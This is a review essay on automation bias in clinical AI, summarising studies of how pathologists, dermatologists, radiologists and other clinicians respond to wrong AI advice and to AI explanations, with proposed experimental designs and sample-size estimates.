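In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate tumour cells first alone and then with AI. The pathologists did better overall with AI, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent. It did appear to make them rely more heavily on the wrong advice when they followed it, so their final estimates were worse.

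A rate of 7% is much lower than the losses in the X-ray studies, and the pathologists had committed to an estimate first. But they were estimating a percentage, so a pathologist who moves slightly towards bad advice may still be close enough to count as right, which isn't possible for a radiologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

Küper and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that affect how much dermatologists rely on AI advice. The participants had 15 years of experience on average, and up to 50. Over 24 sets of images, the advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Dermatologists with a stronger general tendency to trust technology reported more trust in this system, and in turn relied on it more. Those with more medical experience relied on it less. Both effects were small.

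Küper and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Tschandl and co-workers in which wrong AI advice misled even experienced clinicians. They also suggest helping doctors spot the AI's errors if they are less experienced and readily trust technology, and encouraging experienced doctors to reconsider their first decisions.

It may be hard to predict which experts will follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues measured several characteristics, including experience, and none significantly predicted which doctors would err on both cases that came with wrong advice. Some of the doctors who erred on both were among the more accurate overall. Xu and colleagues found that deferential physicians scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking, which used puzzles with tempting wrong answers. However, the "deferential" label partly measures a lack of knowledge about skin disease, so this is weak evidence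 about who defers.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Differences in how accurate the experts were without advice, and in whether they answered before seeing it, probably explain much of the conflict. The primary care physicians got few cases right on their own, so wrong advice could change few correct answers, while the radiologists in the chest X-ray study would presumably have got many cases right without help. The physicians, dermatologists and pathologists who seemed to resist wrong advice had also answered before they saw it.

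The kind of expertise also matters. A primary care physician has years of medical training, but one who identifies 11.5% of conditions from photographs has little expertise in that task. She would normally examine the patient and ask about symptoms, which the experiment didn't allow. The radiologists were doing something much closer to their daily work, and they still missed half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. The skin experiment therefore doesn't justify concluding that specialists are even safer.

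The errors in the skin studies came from the classifiers themselves, while researchers planted the errors in the chest X-ray, mammogram and written-case studies. Planted errors might be more convincing, because someone who knows the field can choose a wrong diagnosis that fits the image. Or they might be easier to spot than a classifier's mistakes on unusual cases. None of these studies compared the two kinds of error.

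A decisive experiment would give students, general physicians and specialists the same images, chosen so that each group gets a fair number right without help. Only some of the wrong recommendations would look plausible to a specialist. The researchers would randomly assign participants to answer before seeing the advice, to see it immediately or to receive none.

For people who answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could count how often they switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. For people who saw the advice immediately, the researchers could compare how often they gave the machine's wrong diagnosis with how often the unadvised group gave it. With the skin photographs, either measure would reveal a physician who had swapped one wrong diagnosis for another.

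The experiment would also have to measure how people responded to correct advice. If specialists gave up fewer right answers than students but accepted just as many corrections, they would be telling good advice from bad. If they changed their answers less often in both cases, they would merely be harder to persuade, and would do worse than students when the machine was very accurate.

Testing whether expertise protects against wrong advice would take more data than the skin experiment collected. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that abandons 15% of its right answers after wrong advice from one that abandons 30%, researchers need about 120 cases per group in which someone starts out right and then receives wrong advice. If participants are right 60% of the time without help, that takes about 200 wrong recommendations per group. If they are right only 11.5% of the time, as the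 primary care physicians were, it takes more than 1,000.

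## Whether the machine's reasons help experts tell right from wrong

Seeing the machine's reasons might help an expert who struggles to recognise a wrong recommendation. Poor reasons could expose a wrong answer, and good ones could persuade a sceptical expert to accept a correction. But reasons may simply make experts more willing to follow the machine, whether or not it is right.

### More accurate but no more discerning

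An explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong only if it raises their acceptance of right advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice. The invented figures below describe doctors who receive a machine's recommendations with and without reasons. A decision counts as correct if the doctor accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| Invented figures | Without reasons | With reasons |
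|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40% | 55% |
| Difference between the two | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right 90% of the time | 69% | 81% |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right 30% of the time | 63% | 57% |

The reasons raise acceptance by 15 points for right and wrong recommendations alike, so the doctors are no better at telling them apart. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the doctors still make 12 more correct decisions in every 100. A hospital that measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reasons had improved its doctors' judgement.

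If p is the machine's accuracy, the change in the share of correct decisions is

p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

If a machine were right 90% of the time and its reasons led doctors to accept 5 percentage points more of its right advice and 30 points more of its wrong advice, the share of correct decisions would still rise by 1.5 points, even though the doctors had become much worse at telling right advice from wrong.

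To apply the test, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same recommendations without reasons. If they instead compare explained recommendations with no recommendations, they credit the reasons with any benefit that comes from the recommendations themselves. They also need enough wrong recommendations to measure how people respond to them, and some well-known experiments included none.

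### Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. They typed each diagnosis in their own words, giving 2,020 assessments in total.

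The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others received advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
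|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | +2.5 points | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

The figures are ranges because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. For the list, following the advice means giving the top diagnosis. Of the differences from no AI, only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

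Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with about 28% for those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the list followed wrong advice more than twice as often as those who saw the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. The results on wrong advice support that conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone.

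These figures are imprecise because the model made few mistakes. It was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning and in five with the diagnosis alone, which gives 92 and 120 decisions to compare. Even if every decision were independent, the true rate with reasoning could be from 10 points lower to 14 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Reasoning could still have a useful effect when the advice is wrong, but the experiment did not find one.

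Some of the 7.2 points also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time and would otherwise have missed the diagnosis in these additional cases, the extra correct answers add about 4.5 points to their accuracy.

One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed a mass behind the eye and others in her liver. The step-by-step output cited the long blindness as a sign of an old eye disease and gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma that had spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma. A radiologist who saw the list therefore got worse advice as well as a different kind of explanation.

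After the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better than those who saw only a diagnosis. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Radiologists' accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. With accuracy that high, the model must have been right in nearly all of them, so this comparison provides little evidence about how radiologists handle its mistakes.

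Another result gives reason to doubt that the radiologists were checking the steps closely. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. The quality of the reasoning made little difference to what they did, though they may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the faulty reasons.

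The list produced poor results even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, and Herrewijnen and colleagues had suggested that a model could set out the evidence for each. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, and most radiologists still followed the top one.

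### Written reasons and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that written reasons can make wrong advice harder to reject. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

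Every participant saw 20 cases in each of four formats: the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The model had learned from radiologists' routine reports how to write explanations, and it wrote each one to fit the finding it had already predicted.

Over all cases, the explanation format made no significant difference to accuracy, but text alone lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were right 7.3 percentage points less often with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less often than with a heat map alone. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants were most accurate with text alone, by about six points. Both results could come from participants' tendency to agree with the AI more often when they saw text (67.3% of the time, compared with an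 average of 63.8% in the other formats).

Kayser and colleagues also asked three experienced radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This accuracy is different from faithfulness, and it can accompany a wrong diagnosis. For example, an explanation may correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

The researchers divided the cases according to whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice:

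| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Match: the explanation can reveal the error | Mismatch: the explanation can mislead |
| Right advice | Mismatch: the explanation can confuse | Match: the explanation can convince |

When the explanation's accuracy matched the advice's, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than with the advice alone and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. When the two did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Text did the most harm when accurate explanations accompanied wrong advice, making participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

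Combining text with a heat map is therefore promising, but the benefit depends on whether the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice. A hospital can't show explanations only when the two match, because it doesn't know in advance whether the advice is right. It could, however, choose a system whose explanations get visibly worse when its answers are wrong. Many of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made several comparisons, so their sizes are uncertain.

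A developer who relied on participants' opinions would have made the wrong choice. Participants ranked text alone highest and heat maps lowest. On average, they thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had set both to the same accuracy. They also rated individual written explanations the most useful for deciding whether the AI was right.

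### Image explanations and a biased model

Heat maps alone have not reliably protected clinicians from biased models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was systematically biased. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

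Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI, but 11.3 points less accurate with a biased model's predictions alone. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and clinicians still did about nine points worse than without AI.

This is the most direct evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, because it involves hundreds of working clinicians and a kind of error that explanations might be expected to expose. But the result applies only to image explanations, which can show which area influenced a prediction without showing what the model inferred from it. A biased model might respond to the right part of the lung and still predict the wrong disease. The 4.4-point gain is also relative to unaided clinicians, so some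 of it may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

A smaller experiment also found little benefit from this kind of display. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in 2026, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The last improvement was not significant. These figures measure only overall accuracy, so the maps may have made right and wrong advice more persuasive to the same degree, or may have had no effect on either.

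### Influence without trust

Reasons can change what clinicians do without changing what they say about the machine. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), 28 healthcare providers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, estimated patients' chances of having a heart attack in the near future. Each assessed two patients, giving one estimate before seeing the machine's prediction and another after. For one patient, they saw only the prediction. For the other, they also saw which conditions in the patient's history had influenced it and which other conditions would have changed it if they had been present.

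The median weight of advice, the measure that Yaniv used, was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate when they saw no explanation. Yet participants did not report significantly more trust in the system when it included the explanation, and their confidence in their answers did not increase more. Many disliked the explanation. One doctor said that it put too much on the screen and slowed the decision.

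The explanation influenced people who found it unsatisfactory, so their opinion of it is a poor guide to its effect. But Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients for whom the machine was right, so moving towards its prediction was always an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants would have moved as far towards a wrong prediction.

The same problem affects *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 121 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely judged whether patients had strep throat from their symptoms and a photograph of the throat. For the first four cases, participants saw the Centor Score, a standard rule that estimates the likelihood of strep from signs such as fever and swollen glands. For the next four,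 they saw a mock-up AI's diagnosis with either the AI's accuracy figures, the features that supported the diagnosis, or photographs of similar cases.

| Support | Agreement with the support | Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | Patients without strep whom participants would still send for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor Score | 42% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with supporting features | 63% | 4.62 | 51% |
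| AI with similar cases | 76% | 4.82 | 40% |

Participants agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor Score, but they reported significantly less trust in the AI when it came with accuracy figures or supporting features. Participants in those two groups also asked for more tests to confirm that a patient did not have strep. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced decisions even though participants consciously distrusted it.

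The comparison with the Centor Score exaggerates this. The AI displayed only "positive" or "negative", while the score gave patients who had strep just an 11% to 17% chance of having it. A clinician who predicted "negative" for such a patient was using the score sensibly, but the researchers counted this as disagreement. Comparing the versions of the AI with each other is fairer. Participants agreed with it significantly more often, by 13 points, when they saw similar cases than when they saw supporting features, but their trust did not differ significantly. The AI was always right in this study too, and every group that saw its diagnosis also saw some supporting information.

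Explanations don't always make a recommendation more influential. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 study, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions significantly, but adding the factors behind a suggestion had no further effect. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more influenced by them than the others were. Explanations did influence participants in Panigutti and colleagues' study, but most of those participants were nurses, who may have had less firm views about the risk of a heart attack than intensive care doctors have about doses they decide on routinely. That could explain the different results.

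### When a good explanation misleads

Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, use the term "white-box paradox" for the risk that a clear and reassuring explanation will mislead the person it is meant to help. They cite other researchers' experiments in which explanations increased automation bias, and they studied how cardiologists perceive explanations that may be wrong.

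In the study, 25 residents and 19 specialists in Siena diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the AI's explanations, 40% of which were wrong or not fully relevant. Participants rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was.

Clinicians rated correct explanations only slightly higher than incorrect ones, and the difference was not significant, which suggests that they could not recognise bad reasons. Residents gave higher ratings than specialists. Residents' trust in the AI also rose over the experiment, while specialists' trust did not change significantly.

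Participants who rated the explanations more highly changed their diagnoses more often. The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for right to wrong, though the second was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people who find explanations convincing are easier to sway toward either a right or a wrong diagnosis. It doesn't prove that the explanations caused the changes, because the same participants may have been more open to the AI's advice in general. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the reasons on trust from the effect of the advice.

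The wrong explanations were also concentrated in the difficult recordings. Four of the six had one, compared with none of the five simple recordings. Participants therefore saw most of the wrong explanations where they were least able to judge them. This made the test harder, but a real system might well produce its worst explanations for the hardest cases too.

### Comparing the experiments

The experiments' results disagree partly because the experiments differed in what they showed clinicians and in how often the advice was wrong.

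| Study | Form of the reasons | Quality of the reasons | What clinicians could compare them with | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step text or a list of diagnoses | Mixed, including flawed reasons for right diagnoses | Patient description and scans | 20% with steps, 35% with the list, 25% with neither |
| Kayser and colleagues | Text, heat map or both | Ranged widely, as rated by radiologists | X-ray and patient details | 30% |
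| Jabbour and colleagues | Image explanations | Came from a standard or a biased model | Patient description | Depended on the model |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Highlighted medical history with a written summary | Most participants found it unsatisfactory | Full medical history | None |
| Gomez and colleagues | Accuracy figures, features or similar cases | Designed by the researchers | Symptoms and a photograph | None |
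| Cabitza and colleagues | Text written by a cardiologist | 40% wrong or not fully relevant | Electrocardiogram | 30% |

No form of explanation in these experiments reliably made clinicians reject more wrong advice than they did when they saw the recommendation alone. Explanations more often changed how much clinicians followed the machine overall, and sometimes they had no clear effect. Accuracy improved mainly where the advice was usually right. The skin experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues also fits this pattern, since physicians' accuracy rose most when they saw a prediction without an explanation.

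Text explanations made wrong advice more acceptable to the non-specialists in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, but step-by-step text did not clearly do so among Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists. The radiologists may have been better able to check the text, because they had more relevant experience and could quickly reread the written description it referred to. The non-specialists had to find what the text described in an X-ray, which is much of the skill they lacked. A heat map may have helped them by showing where to look. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because the two experiments also used different models, tasks and kinds of text.

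With the image on the screen, clinicians can check a reason only if it points to something specific. If the explanation mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, a clinician who can read X-rays can look there, but "findings consistent with pneumonia" gives them nothing in particular to look for. Even a specific reason can be true without supporting the diagnosis, as when the fluid is there but has another cause. These experiments offer some indirect support for Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify an answer, but none varied how easily clinicians could check the reasons while keeping everything else the same.

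### How to separate checkable reasons from convincing ones

An experiment could do this with two explanations for each recommendation. One would give specific facts that the expert can check against the case, and the other would be equally long and confident but more general. For the 91-year-old woman recommended 2.5 mg of apixaban, the checkable explanation might be that her weight of 63 kg is below the 60 kg cut-off, which the expert can see is false. The general one might be that her low weight favours a cautious dose.

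The two versions need to be equally convincing, which is difficult, because otherwise a difference in results could come from persuasiveness alone. The researchers could first show both versions to a separate group of experts without the case details. These experts couldn't check the explanations against the case, so how often they accepted each version would measure how persuasive it was. The researchers would then rewrite the explanations until experts accepted both versions equally often.

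In the main experiment, other experts would see the full case and the same recommendations, with checkable reasons, general reasons or no reasons, assigned at random. If checking the reasons helps, experts should accept fewer wrong recommendations with checkable reasons than with general reasons or none, without rejecting more right ones. If they accepted as many wrong recommendations with checkable reasons as with general ones, and more with either than with none, the reasons would only be persuading them.

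The wrong recommendations should include some whose reasons are false and others whose reasons are true but insufficient. A doctor can catch a false statement about the patient's weight by reading the chart. But if the machine correctly states that the patient is over 80 and leaves out the other criteria, a doctor who doesn't know that age alone isn't enough could confirm the reason and still prescribe the wrong dose. Checkable reasons might therefore protect experts from some errors and make others more convincing.

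The experiment would need far more wrong advice than most of those above. Researchers need about 170 decisions on wrong advice for each kind of explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 50% to 35%. They need more if each expert makes several of these decisions, because one expert's decisions tend to resemble one another. Spitzer and colleagues had 92 decisions on wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning. If each group had 60 experts, and each expert saw 20 recommendations, six of them wrong, there would be 360 per group, which leaves some allowance for that resemblance.
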